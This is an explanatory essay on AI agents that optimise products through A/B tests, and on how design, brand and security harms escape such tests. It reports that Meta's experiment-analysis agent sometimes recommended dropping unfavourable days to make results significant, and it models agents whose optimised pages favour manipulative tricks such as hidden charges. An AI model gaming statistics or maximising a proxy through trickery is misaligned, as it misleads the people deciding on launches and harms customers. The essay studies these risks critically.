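# Handing hard-to-test goals to AI systems: what A/B tests miss about design, brand and security

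## Background: goals, tests and what it means to hand a goal to an AI system

Handing a goal to an AI system means telling it what to achieve and letting it choose the steps. Companies do this with *agents*, AI systems that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor or an e-mail service, without a person directing each step. An online shop might give an agent the goal of raising sales. The agent writes a new version of a page, an automated test compares it with the old one, and the shop keeps whichever sells more. When the test measures what the company wants, the agent can try hundreds of ideas without anyone needing to look at most of them. But a company usually has other goals too, such as good design, an undamaged brand and a secure product. These are *hard-to-test goals* because there is often no quick, cheap and reliable way to test whether they have been met,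 and they can suffer even as sales rise.

### How an A/B test works

An A/B test shows two versions of a product, usually the current one and a new one, to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what the groups do. Each group, together with the version it sees, is an *arm* of the test. Because the assignment is random, the groups differ only by chance and by the version they see. If their behavior differs by more than chance would explain, the version is the cause.

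Take a shop that shows a new checkout page to 100,000 visitors and the old page to another 100,000. It watches the *conversion rate*, the share of visitors who do what the company wants, which here means buying something. With the old page 4,000 people buy (4.0%), and with the new page 4,300 do (4.3%). Is a gap of 0.3 percentage points more than luck? The yardstick is the *standard error*, roughly the size of gap that chance would typically produce between two identical pages. A visitor either buys or does not, and the variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the conversion rate. Adding the two arms together gives

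standard error = √[(0.040 × 0.960 + 0.043 × 0.957) / 100,000] ≈ 0.00089,

or about 0.09 percentage points. The observed gap is therefore about 3.4 standard errors wide. The customary bar is 1.96, and two identical pages would produce a gap of 3.4, in one direction or the other, less than once in a thousand tests. The size of the gain remains uncertain: a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.47 points.

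The shop also had enough visitors. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) gives a rule of thumb that the number of visitors needed in each arm is 16 times the variance divided by the square of the smallest gain worth detecting. Here that comes to about 68,000, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 0.3 points. The same paper criticizes a published test in which a new page beat the old one by 337%. Only 3 of 82 visitors converted on the old page, and 12 of 75 on the new one. Detecting even a 10% improvement, which is still large, would have taken 41,642 visitors per arm.

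So the shop has learned that the new page caused extra purchases among visitors like these while the test ran, but not that the page is 99.9% certain to be better. "Less than once in a thousand" is a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large *if the pages were in fact equal*. That differs from the probability that the pages are equal, given the gap. Kohavi and colleagues found people confusing the two in books on A/B testing and in the documentation of a company that sells testing software. Calculating the second from the first requires knowing how often new ideas work, and most do not. The success rates in their paper range from 33% at Microsoft, through about 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, to 8% for Airbnb's search. Suppose a company tests 100 ideas, of which 10 really help. With the usual settings, it will find 8 of the 10. It will also pass 2.5% of the 90 useless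 ones, or about two, so about 22% of its winners are flukes. A result as clear as the shop's is much less likely to be a fluke than the average winner, but the average matters to a company that keeps dozens of winners.

The shop also hasn't learned anything about what it did not count, such as whether buyers were happy a month later or whether the new page stores their card numbers safely. A conversion rate is a *proxy metric*, an easily measured number that stands in for an outcome that is hard to measure. *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development* (2018) defines the main metric of a test as a measure of user behaviour "assumed to correlate with the quality of the service", and the arithmetic above does not support that assumption.

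### Graders, rubrics and guardrails

An A/B test needs live customers and usually takes days or weeks. For much of their work, agents get a faster check from an *automated grader*, which is any program that scores an AI system's work without a person. A set of software tests is one example. A *model judge* is an automated grader that is itself an AI model. It scores or compares work, often using a *rubric*, a written list of criteria with points for each.

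Companies combine these methods. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps staff at Meta read the results of experiments. To test the agent, experts write questions with correct answers. A model judge compares the agent's replies with those answers, and a simpler program checks for values that a correct reply must or must not contain. *A/B Agent* (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, in which five model judges score each proposed change to the shopping recommendations before any customer is involved. They score it for correctness, strength of evidence, completeness, feasibility and novelty. A separate rubric yields an overall score, and the feasible proposal with the highest overall score goes on to a live A/B test.

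A *guardrail metric* is a second number, such as complaints or refunds, that must not get worse if a change is to go out. In practice, this rule is not absolute. Jiang and colleagues rank the versions they have tested by a formula that adds up the gains in the main metrics, each weighted by importance and statistical reliability, and subtracts a penalty for every guardrail that got worse. A large enough gain can then outweigh a small enough loss, depending on weights that somebody has to choose.

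### The loop

An agent can use any of these checks in a loop. It proposes a change, tests it, keeps it if it wins, and uses the result to plan the next change. *AgentX* (2026), another report from Kuaishou, describes a system that does this on the company's own app. One part turns a loose request into specific proposals, a second writes the code, and a third tests the change on a portion of real users and returns a verdict of keep, extend or discard. The system stores failures in a memory that it uses in later rounds. People approve proposals before the coding starts and review cases in which a guardrail metric gets worse. Kuaishou reports that the system turned 374 ideas into 10 launchable changes in three weeks, worth over 100 million yuan a year in revenue.

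Jiang and colleagues published the results of five successive rounds, each on a tenth of the platform's traffic. The second round raised sales in the targeted part of the app by 2.6%, but all four guardrails fell: watch time, sales from live streams, and sales and orders across the platform. By the fifth round, the gain was 4.8% and all four guardrails had turned positive. The agent took 8 days to run its five rounds, while the company's experts took ten rounds and 14 days to reach a gain of 2.7%. These results illustrate the loop working as intended, but they are less decisive than they look. Every guardrail's confidence interval includes zero in both rounds, so neither the falls nor the recoveries can be distinguished from no change. The saving in time is a firmer finding than the agent's lead in sales, which is only about 1.1 standard errors if the published intervals are the usual 95%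 ones.

A higher score is also weak evidence that the idea behind it worked. In one offline experiment in *AgentX*, adding a new component to a model raised its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen good item above a randomly chosen bad one, by 0.0003. The training logs showed that the component's output had stayed near zero, so it is very unlikely to have caused the gain. An agent that kept every change that raised the score would have kept the component without fixing it. The system caught the problem only because its rules required it to state beforehand what the logs should look like if the component was working. A one-line fix then produced a gain of 0.0022.

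Quick, easy testing also makes false positives more likely. With 20 independent comparisons of two identical pages, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant at the usual 5% level. Analysts' time used to limit how many comparisons anyone made, but Meta's AI agent can now check a new metric or time window in seconds. Daley and colleagues found sessions in which staff asked whether any seven-day stretch of their experiment would count as significant. In some, the agent itself recommended dropping the unfavourable days. The researchers' remedy is to audit the sessions and to base launch decisions only on metrics, criteria and durations that the team fixed before the experiment began. The agent does not make launch decisions itself. Its designers initially hoped to automate them, but users most often wanted to look up results, which accounts for 45% of requests.

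### Agents in marketing and online shops

In other systems, agents do choose. For *The Creative Risk of AI-Powered Marketing*, a Newsweek newsletter of December 2026, Mills interviewed Jon Hyman, the technology chief of Braze, which sells software for sending customers e-mails and other messages. In September Braze announced a tool whose agents vary the wording, timing and frequency of messages, and the company claims that an agent can test more than a billion combinations at once. According to Hyman, the agent never settles on a single winner, because it decides again as each customer's behaviour changes. Braze promises on its product page that when a test does produce a winner, it goes live at once, with "no manual rollout".

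Some customers serve as a randomized control group and receive random combinations of the same options the agent chooses from. This is a sound way to test whether the agent chooses better than chance, but it cannot show whether the options were any good or whether customers would have preferred fewer messages.

In the programme for a talk in September, Braze (2026) claimed that its own marketing team had used the tool to try 53,475 combinations on 60,000 contacts, and that click rate rose by 272% and webinar registrations by 235%. These are a vendor's figures for its own product. By these figures, each combination had little more than one contact on average, compared with the shop's 100,000 visitors per arm. With so few contacts, the agent cannot be comparing whole messages as an A/B test does. Presumably it pools what it learns about each subject line or sending time across many messages.

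EMARKETER's *How AI-powered experimentation is transforming ecommerce optimization* (2026) describes a similar case in online retail. A former e-commerce chief executive had a system of agents that devises, runs and analyses website tests, and it had won seven tests out of seven. About 30% of such tests succeed. At that rate, seven straight wins would happen by luck about once in 4,600 runs of seven tests, so luck alone is a poor explanation for any one person's record. But the head of Intelligems, a testing vendor, singled this record out as the best the company had seen, and the best of many records will look remarkable. A win also means only that the chosen metric went up.

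The AI company Anthropic runs such a loop on its own products. Its head of growth, Amol Avasare, described it in April 2026 in an interview with Lenny's Newsletter, *Head of Growth (Anthropic): “Claude is growing itself at this point”*. Anthropic's model Claude looks for opportunities, builds changes, checks them for quality and fit with the brand, and analyses the results. So far the changes have been small, mostly to wording and the interface. Avasare said the win rate was about that of a product manager with two or three years' experience, and below that of a senior one. People still approve what goes out, and brand is one of the things they check.

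### Three ways a goal can be hard to test

People call a goal "ambiguous" or "hard to test" for at least three different reasons, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes nobody has said what counts as success. "Make the checkout page look better" doesn't specify for whom it should look better, or how much speed or familiarity can be sacrificed. Someone has to decide this, because a test can't measure success until it has been defined. *AgentX* handles loose requests by writing down the main objective, the forbidden changes and the questions still open. When an answer is missing, the system either looks for it or uses a cautious default. That is sensible engineering, but a default is also a decision about what the company wants, and perhaps nobody at the company made it.

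In other cases everyone agrees on what success is, but the A/B test does not measure it. The shop wants a checkout page from which a thief cannot steal card numbers. The 200,000 visitors in the test came to shop, and they buy as much from a page with a security hole as from a page without one. Testing with more visitors would not help. The shop needs a different test, in which someone tries to break in.

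Sometimes success can be measured, but only slowly or at great cost. If the shop wants customers who still trust it in three years, it has to wait three years to measure that. An agent that runs a new round every few days cannot wait that long, so it will use a number that is available sooner.

Design quality is hard to test mainly because people do not agree on how to define it, and partly because a conversion rate registers only the faults that stop people buying. Brand is hard to test mostly because a reputation builds up and wears away over years, though a company that has never decided what it wants to stand for also lacks a definition to test against. Security is the clearest case of success that does not show in the test. Cost is also part of the problem, because only a real break-in would settle beyond doubt whether a system is secure.

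### Two views of how far this can go

One view is that someone can write a good enough metric or rubric for most goals. Avasare takes a similar view of brand, telling Lenny's Newsletter that a company can put its guidelines, with clear dos and don'ts, into a file that the model consults. As models get better at using such files, Avasare said, the need for human review "really, really decreases significantly". The host, Lenny Rachitsky, added that a company can always withdraw a change that turns out badly. That is a strong argument when the change is to the text on a button, but a weaker one when it could leak customers' data, because a leak can't be undone.

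Jiang and colleagues found that their model judge's scores tracked how strategies performed with real customers, with a correlation of 0.67 for the overall score and 0.74 for correctness alone. Given one strategy that had raised the main metric and one that had lowered it, the judge's overall score ranked the better one higher 87% of the time. This is impressive for a check that costs almost nothing. But the score predicts the result of an A/B test, so a rubric can match the test perfectly and still miss whatever the test leaves out.

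Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) take the opposing view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describing "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". They accept that AI has made rapid progress wherever success is easy to verify, and they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their main evidence is an experiment in which leading agents attempted open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Research papers are quite different from checkout pages, and the experiment does not show that the gap is permanent. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it regularly with better models.

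Hyman is closer to this second view, telling Mills that creative quality and strategic fit still need human judgement and that "strategic decisions that define purpose, identity and risk should stay with the marketer". Hyman's company, Braze, sells agents, but its customers are marketers, who are likely to welcome that position. Even so, Hyman and Avasare disagree about whether an experienced person can list in advance what they would notice in a piece of work. If that is possible, a correlation of 0.67 still doesn't show whether a high score on the list would indicate good work after an agent has spent a few hundred rounds finding out what scores well.

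## Theory: why a sound A/B test can miss a serious harm

The shop's checkout test was sound, and the gap between 4.0% and 4.3% was too large to put down to chance. If the shop has 5.2 million visitors a year and earns $10 profit on each order, the new page brings in 15,600 extra orders a year, worth $156,000 in profit. The page can still leave the shop worse off. An A/B test measures the difference between its two arms, so a harm affects the result only if it occurs before the test ends, happens often enough to stand out from chance, affects one arm more than the other, and leaves evidence that somebody records. A security hole, for example, may do no harm until an attacker finds it.

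### Five ways a harm can escape the test

Some harms appear after the test ends. Suppose the new page wins by hiding the delivery charge until the last step. This is *manipulative design* (often called a dark pattern), an interface that gets users to do something they would not choose if they understood it. In the test, 4,300 people buy from the new page and 4,000 from the old one. If each buyer on the old page places one more order over the following year, the old page yields 8,000 orders in all. The new page falls behind if annoyed customers cut their repeat orders by more than 14%, but a two-week test ends before most of those orders are due. Two weeks is a normal length for a test. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts on online experiments put typical durations at between three days and three months. The experts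 agreed that platforms care most about outcomes that take longer than that to appear. Long field experiments are needed to measure how often early and late effects point in opposite directions.

Other harms are too rare for the test to detect reliably. Suppose one visitor in 1,000 complains about the old page, and the new page makes complaints a fifth more common. The shop can expect about 100 complaints about the old page and 120 about the new one, but two identical pages would produce a gap that wide roughly one time in six. By the rule of thumb used earlier for the conversion rate, detecting the rise reliably would take 400,000 visitors per arm, four times as many as the shop had. Very large companies have the same problem. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (Jannach and Jugovac, 2019) reports that it is hard to trace a difference in Netflix cancellations to a change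 in the recommendations, because so few subscribers cancel.

A harm that falls equally on both arms of an A/B test cancels out. Let *g* be the gain from showing a visitor the new page, and *h* the harm that the page's existence does to every customer, whichever version they saw. The new arm's result is *g* − *h*, the old arm's is −*h*, and the difference is *g*, however large *h* is. Bad publicity can work like this, and so can a data breach, since a thief who gets in through the new page may copy the card details of customers who saw only the old one. The test also misses harm to people who never visit the shop, because they are in neither arm. Anderson observes in *Why Information Security is Hard* that computer users may happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect themselves, but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop criminals using their machines to attack Amazon or Microsoft.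 Similarly, a shop's conversion rate might not change if its hijacked website was attacking strangers.

Other harms depend on an attacker who has not yet acted, and even a vast number of ordinary users may not reveal them. *Guarantees in Security* (Böhme, 2024) recalls a hacking contest at which one person, Manfred Paul, demonstrated attacks on Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge. Chrome alone has 3.5 billion users, but their ordinary browsing had not been enough to get the security holes fixed.

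Finally, a harm may occur during the test, in one arm only and in large numbers, and still go unnoticed because the test did not record it. When a medical trial reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Similarly, a shop that keeps orders in one database and refunds in another may compare the arms only on orders and miss a rise in refunds.

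### A breach that costs more than the winning page earns

Now suppose the new page has a flaw that raises the yearly chance of a serious breach from 1% to 3%, and that a breach would cost the shop $10 million. The extra expected loss is

(0.03 − 0.01) × $10,000,000 = $200,000 a year,

against a gain of $156,000. On average, the page that won the test costs the shop $44,000 a year.

The test would almost certainly not reveal this. A yearly risk of 3% is about 0.12% over two weeks, so the odds are roughly 850 to 1 that the shop sees no breach while the test runs. Even a breach would be weak evidence against the new page, because a third of the risk was there with the old page too. Waiting longer would not help a single shop much. At 3% a year, the chance of ten years without a breach is 0.97¹⁰, or 74%, so a manager who kept the new page for a decade would probably see more than $1.5 million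 in extra profit and no breach. To tell a 3% risk from a 1% risk by counting breaches, someone would need to watch nearly 800 shops with each page for a year.

The decision depends on whether the flaw adds more than 1.56 percentage points to the yearly risk, the point at which the expected loss equals the gain. An A/B test cannot measure that added risk, however many shoppers it includes. The 1% and 3% are invented for this example, and a real shop would need estimates from someone who had looked at the page and knew what attackers do. Such estimates are rough, but they are better than leaving the risk out, which amounts to estimating it at zero.

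Expected value may also be too lenient a standard, because a loss of $10 million could bankrupt a shop of this size. The $10 million also includes only the shop's own losses. Anderson compares countries with different rules for disputed withdrawals from cash machines. In the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong. Banks in those three countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security. If a shop can leave its customers and their banks to pay for a breach, the insecure page may be profitable even when the shop calculates its own expected losses correctly.

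### What a clean record can show

A record with no incidents puts some limit on a risk. If each of *n* independent trials has the same probability *p* of a bad event, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This value is the 95% upper bound on *p*, a result known as the *rule of three*.

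Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule of three when their peers reported operations without complications. The bound it gives can be loose. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss an example in which 167 patients receive a new X-ray contrast agent without a serious reaction. The upper bound on the risk is 3/167, or 1.8%. The old agent's known risk is 0.15%, so the new agent could still be twelve times as dangerous.

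The rule works well for some of the shop's worries. If none of the 100,000 visitors to the new page was charged twice, the bound is 3 in 100,000, or at most 156 double charges a year. The shop could tolerate that, and the assumptions are reasonable because every checkout is a new trial of the same software.

The rule of three's assumptions are not reasonable for attackers. The rule needs trials, and 100,000 people buying shoes test the checkout but not its defences. It also needs a constant probability, but the chance that a visitor steals the customer file is close to zero until somebody finds a security hole, and close to one for whoever finds it, who may then tell others. Counting years instead of visitors does not solve the problem. Even if breaches happened at random, the shop would need 100 years without one to bring the upper bound on the risk down to 3% a year, and its software would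 change long before then.

Winkler and colleagues object more generally that an upper bound is not an estimate. Their interest began when one author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three upper bound as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. Using an estimate that also drew on expert knowledge of the test gave 5.3%. The cautiously high false-positive rate had made the disorder look too unlikely. The shop's equivalent of that expert knowledge is what its engineers know about the page before anyone visits it.

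Deliberately searching for holes gives much better evidence than ordinary shopping does, but it can still miss the hole an attacker finds. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours a year will find about 10,000, with a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. Anderson gives these figures as 100,000 and 10%, but his own assumptions lead to the lower ones, which make his point stronger.

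The example assumes that bugs are scattered at random and that an attacker needs only one. Anderson himself notes that a single fix may remove a whole class of bugs. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, lists defences that work even when bugs remain. Sandboxing can force an attacker to find several bugs instead of one, and hashing passwords makes a stolen password file less valuable. A shop that never stores card numbers reduces the harm from a breach even if it finds no bugs.

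### Herley's argument that nobody can observe security

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, goes further and argues that no observation can show a system to be secure. Herley defines a secure system as one that will avoid bad outcomes. On this definition, a single breach shows that a system is not secure, but no period without a breach shows that it is, because one may still come.

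So claims about what security *requires* can't be refuted. For example, to refute the claim that every secure shop must make its customers change their passwords regularly, someone would have to produce a secure shop that doesn't, and nobody can identify a secure shop. Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but that doesn't refute the claim that security requires a stronger password, because it doesn't prove his account was secure.

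A company can test a weaker claim, such as that a measure *improves* security, by applying the measure to one group of users and comparing outcomes with another group, as in an A/B test. If the protected group suffers fewer break-ins, the claim is established. If the two groups fare the same, the measure might still be worth having, for three reasons that Herley gives. First, passengers on ships with and without lifeboats have the same experience until a ship sinks. Second, attackers may be using an easier route for now, and may turn to the one this measure blocks when the easier one closes. Third, if an attack strikes one user in a million each year, detecting a significant difference would probably take millions of users and several years. All three reasons apply to a checkout test with no breaches in either group.

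The argument depends on the security claim having no time limit. Anyone can check "no breach within twelve months" after twelve months, and an insurer that covers thousands of similar shops can estimate how often that claim fails. A claim that some defence is *sufficient* is also easy to refute, because one successful attack is enough. A company can therefore learn a good deal by paying someone to break in, although it learns less from a failed attempt than from a successful one. Herley also accepts claims that state their conditions. For example, an engineer can measure in an afternoon whether a stolen password file takes longer to crack when the passwords are longer. So the argument refutes the claim that a test has shown the page to be secure, but it gives no reason to think that all pages are equally risky.

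The same argument also weakens the case for relying on experts. Events can't prove a reviewer wrong for insisting on one more safeguard. Herley's main complaint is that safeguards pile up for this reason, with no evidence to rank them by. He cites a survey of 231 security experts who differed widely on which advice to ordinary users mattered most. If the shop replaces the A/B test with an expert, the expert will at least look for the security hole, but not every safeguard the expert demands will be worth adding.

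Mathematical proof, unlike testing, covers every case at once, but only within a model of the system. Böhme's example is seL4, the small core of an operating system. Its developers wrote 8,700 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof that it kept secrets from programs with no right to them. Spectre, an attack that infers secrets from tiny differences in how long a processor takes, appeared four years later. The proof did not rule it out because the model left out timing. Google's image-cropping tool for Android shows the same gap in an everyday product. For about five years, it marked the cropped part of a picture as removed but left the data in the file. The picture looked as users expected, but someone who had cropped out a card number might still be sharing it.

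Böhme concludes that developers should treat each successful attack as a counterexample, fix both the system and the method that missed the hole, and then look for the next hole. An agent could run this loop too, but each round would test the product by trying to break into it.

### When the metric rises and the goal falls

The shop's metric measured sales correctly but missed something else. A proxy metric can also be wrong about the outcome it stands for, as in a well-known case from medicine. Patients who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and doctors hoped that suppressing them would prevent deaths. In a trial that Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026) review in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, 755 such patients received one of two drugs, encainide or flecainide, and 743 received a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial early, after an average of ten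 months, because patients on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on the placebo. The review argues that doctors have since applied this result too widely, and that flecainide may be safe for other heart patients. That makes the suppression of extra heartbeats harder to use as a proxy, because how well it works can depend on the group of patients.

Chen, Geng and Jia (2007), in *Criteria for surrogate end points*, named this kind of reversal the *surrogate paradox*. "Surrogate" is the medical word for a proxy. The paradox occurs when a treatment improves the proxy, and improving the proxy is good for the true outcome, but the treatment makes the true outcome worse.

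A small example shows how all three can hold. Of 100 visitors to the shop, 80 decide whether to buy regardless of the page, and buying leads each of them to place one extra order later. The other 20 buy only if they see the new page, and they regret it, so each places one fewer order later. Averaged over all 100 visitors, buying adds (80 − 20)/100 = 0.6 later orders. The new page adds 20 purchases but reduces later orders by 20, because the only visitors it persuades to buy are the 20 who regret it.

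The statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed three questions to ask of any proxy, which *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* sets out for doctors. They also apply to a checkout page. First, might the change harm the true outcome by a route that bypasses the proxy? A hidden charge can damage trust even among people who don't buy. Second, might something else explain why the proxy and the outcome go together? Loyal customers buy often because they like the shop, and getting someone to buy more does not make them like it. Third, might the change move the proxy for different people than those for whom the proxy matters, as with the 20 regretful buyers? Answering "probably not" to all three justifies more confidence, but the answers are judgements that somebody has to make. Statisticians have since derived conditions that rule out the paradox, some of them testable, and *A Distributionally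 Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists several. Testing them generally requires data on the true outcome, which a company with only a proxy lacks.

A proxy that has passed all these checks may still fail once people start aiming at it. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the better-known wording of *Goodhart's law*, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." Sigerson and colleagues give an example from online platforms. A company finds that users who are active seven days after a change tend to be active after sixty, and adopts the seven-day figure as its proxy. A team then sends every user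 a notification on day seven. The seven-day figure rises, but sixty-day activity may not, because notifications were not the reason the two were linked.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. The notification is an example of the *causal* kind, in which someone changes the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. In the *regressional* kind, the proxy is the goal plus some error, so the option that scores highest has probably been lucky and will fall short of its score. In the *extremal* kind, a relationship that held among ordinary cases breaks down among extreme ones. In the *adversarial* kind, someone with other aims exploits the proxy. The regressional kind alone would be tolerable, since a lucky winner is usually still better than average. The shop needs to know when choosing the highest scorer does worse than choosing at random.

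### What more search does

A simple model gives an answer. Suppose each version of a page has a quality *q*, which makes people want to buy, and an amount of trickery *t*, which makes them buy without wanting to. Across all the versions an agent might produce, *q* and *t* are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, so zero is average and most values lie between −2 and 2. Both raise sales, but trickery costs the company more in the long run than quality gains it:

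conversion = *q* + *t*

true value = *q* − 1.5*t*

The agent generates *n* versions, measures conversion without error, and keeps the one that converts best. Since *q* and *t* contribute to conversion in the same way, each accounts for half of a version's conversion *C* on average. The version's expected true value is therefore *C*/2 − 1.5 × *C*/2 = −*C*/4. Conversion has a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 10 draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.24. So with 10 versions, the winner has an average conversion of about 2.18 and an average true value of about −0.54. With 1,000 versions, these averages are about 4.58 and −1.15.

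| Versions tested | Winner's average quality | Winner's average trickery | True value if trickery costs 1.5 | True value if trickery costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.09 | −0.54 | +0.54 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.29 | −1.15 | +1.15 |

A version picked at random has an expected true value of zero, so testing 1,000 versions and picking the winner is worse, on average, than not testing. The winner is of high quality, and a designer asked only about quality would praise it. Anyone who checked the metric against quality would also be encouraged, because conversion and quality have a correlation of 0.71 in this model, slightly higher than the 0.67 between Kuaishou's model judge and its live results. The harm is also easy to miss in individual cases, because about a quarter of the winners of 1,000-version tests still have a positive true value.

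Whether testing more versions helps or harms the company depends on how much harm trickery does. With a coefficient of *k* in place of 1.5, the winner's expected true value is (1 − *k*)/2 times its conversion. If *k* is below 1, this value is positive and grows with every version tested. The right-hand column of the table shows *k* = 0.5, where the agent still fills the page with tricks, but more search makes the company better off. If *k* is exactly 1, search achieves nothing, and if *k* is above 1, it does harm. Measurement error makes the winner less extreme but does not change the sign, so a company with noisy tests gains less from search when *k* is below 1 and loses less when it is above 1.

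The arithmetic is a special case of a formula that Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They write the metric as the goal plus a discrepancy, both normally distributed and possibly correlated. Under strong selection, the expected goal then rises or falls according to the sign of

Var(goal) + Cov(goal, discrepancy).

For the shop, the discrepancy is 2.5*t*, and the sum is 3.25 − 3.75 = −0.5. Majka and El-Mhamdi consider only cases where the goal varies more than the discrepancy. The sum is then always positive, and they call the result "benign" because the goal keeps improving even as the metric becomes less informative among the top scorers. The shop does not meet that condition, because the variance is 3.25 for the goal and 6.25 for the discrepancy. A company might be safe if its versions differed mainly in how good they were, and only a little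 in how far conversion misrepresented them.

Trickery may not follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. Most versions of a page might contain hardly any trickery, while a few contain an enormous amount. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied metrics with such heavy-tailed errors, assuming the errors were independent of the goal. They found that strong selection does no harm when errors are normal. But when extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme values of the goal, the top scorers are mostly the versions with the largest errors, and further selection can make the goal worse. Their calculations suggest that in this setting, a metric with a 0.99 correlation with the goal doesn't justify selecting more strictly than the top 14%, and that safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995. An agent that keeps the best of 1,000 versions is selecting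 the top 0.1%.

The model does not show that real agents make things worse by testing more. It assumes that trickery varies as much as quality, that the agent draws its versions at random, and that a company will keep whatever wins. Designers with scruples would produce less trickery, and an agent that learns from its earlier winners might produce more. Finding out whether *k* is above or below 1 for hidden charges, or for nagging, requires measuring what customers do later.

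### What longer tests and guardrail metrics repair

A defender of A/B tests can reply that these faults lie in the choice of metric and duration, not in randomisation. The heart trial supports this, because random assignment let doctors discover that the drugs were killing people once they counted deaths instead of heartbeats. A shop that counted repeat orders for a year would likewise detect the harm from the hidden delivery charge. Companies usually do this with a *holdout*, a group of users they keep on the old version for months or years to measure slow effects. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long experiment, and they think even a few are valuable because they show whether to trust the short-term proxy.

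The reply is right about harms that come late and harms that nobody recorded. It is partly right about rare harms, which a larger test will find if the company has enough customers. But when a harm reaches both arms, the comparison fails because it assumes that showing one visitor the new page doesn't affect visitors who see the old one. A company can sometimes avoid this by randomising larger units, such as whole countries, so that customers in different arms seldom affect each other, but it then has a few dozen units to compare instead of 200,000. A better metric or a longer test is little use to a single shop against attackers, as the figure of 800 shops shows, so somebody has to examine the page or attack it.

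Guardrail metrics are the easier fix, and they work best for harms that would otherwise go unrecorded, provided someone has thought of them. Jannach and Jugovac describe an experiment at Google News in which a new method raised clicks on recommended stories by about 30%. The researchers also measured clicks on the page as a whole and found no increase, because the recommendations had "stolen" clicks from elsewhere on it. Guardrails help with late harms if there is an early sign, such as refund requests within the fortnight.

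A guardrail metric can give false comfort when the harm is rare. If one visitor in 1,000 complains, a test with 100,000 visitors per arm will reliably detect only a rise in complaints of about 40% or more. A rule that blocks a release when the rise is statistically significant would let most smaller rises through. A stricter rule would allow the release only if the test ruled out a rise above a stated limit, but the company would need more visitors to pass it. The guardrail also misses harms that affect both arms equally and breaches that have not yet happened, because neither creates a difference between the arms.

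In the selection model, even a noisy guardrail can turn search from harmful to useful. Suppose complaints reflect trickery plus an equal amount of random noise, and the shop ranks versions by conversion minus complaints. The trickery cancels out of the score, and the top-ranked of 1,000 versions has an expected true value of +2.29, compared with −1.15 when the shop ranks by conversion alone.

But suppose there are two equally common and equally harmful kinds of trickery, and customers complain about only one. For example, they notice a hidden charge but not that a countdown timer is fake. With no guardrail, the top-scoring version out of 1,000 would be worth −3.74. Subtracting a perfect measure of the trickery they notice raises this to −1.15. The remaining loss grows as the agent tests more versions, because the search now selects for tricks that customers don't notice.

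## Long field experiments: how often an early gain turns into a loss

Whether more testing helps or harms a company depends on how often a change that raises today's numbers does damage later. Companies that keep tests running for months or years can measure this, but they publish few of the results. The fullest account, by Sigerson and colleagues, is mostly reassuring. Most of its experts, who came from 15 online platforms and four universities, did not think effects commonly change sign, turning an early gain into a loss or an early loss into a gain. They also suspected that published research exaggerates the problem, because reversals make more interesting papers.

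### The evidence that reversals are rare

The best published figures come from Netflix. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, reviewed 200 tests, with 1,098 arms in total, of the algorithms that personalise what subscribers see. For each arm, they used the first 14 days of data to forecast the effect over 63 days, then compared the forecast with the measured effect. A company that launched every version with a significant gain would have made the same decision from the forecast as from the measured effect about 95% of the time. Using the forecasts, it would never have launched a version that was significantly worse over the 63 days.

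Agreement of 95% is easier to reach when most ideas have no effect. The forecasts selected 65% of the versions that deserved a launch at two months, and 79% of the versions they selected did deserve one. Together with the 95% agreement, these figures imply that only about 10% of all versions deserved a launch, so launching nothing would have matched the two-month decision about 90% of the time.

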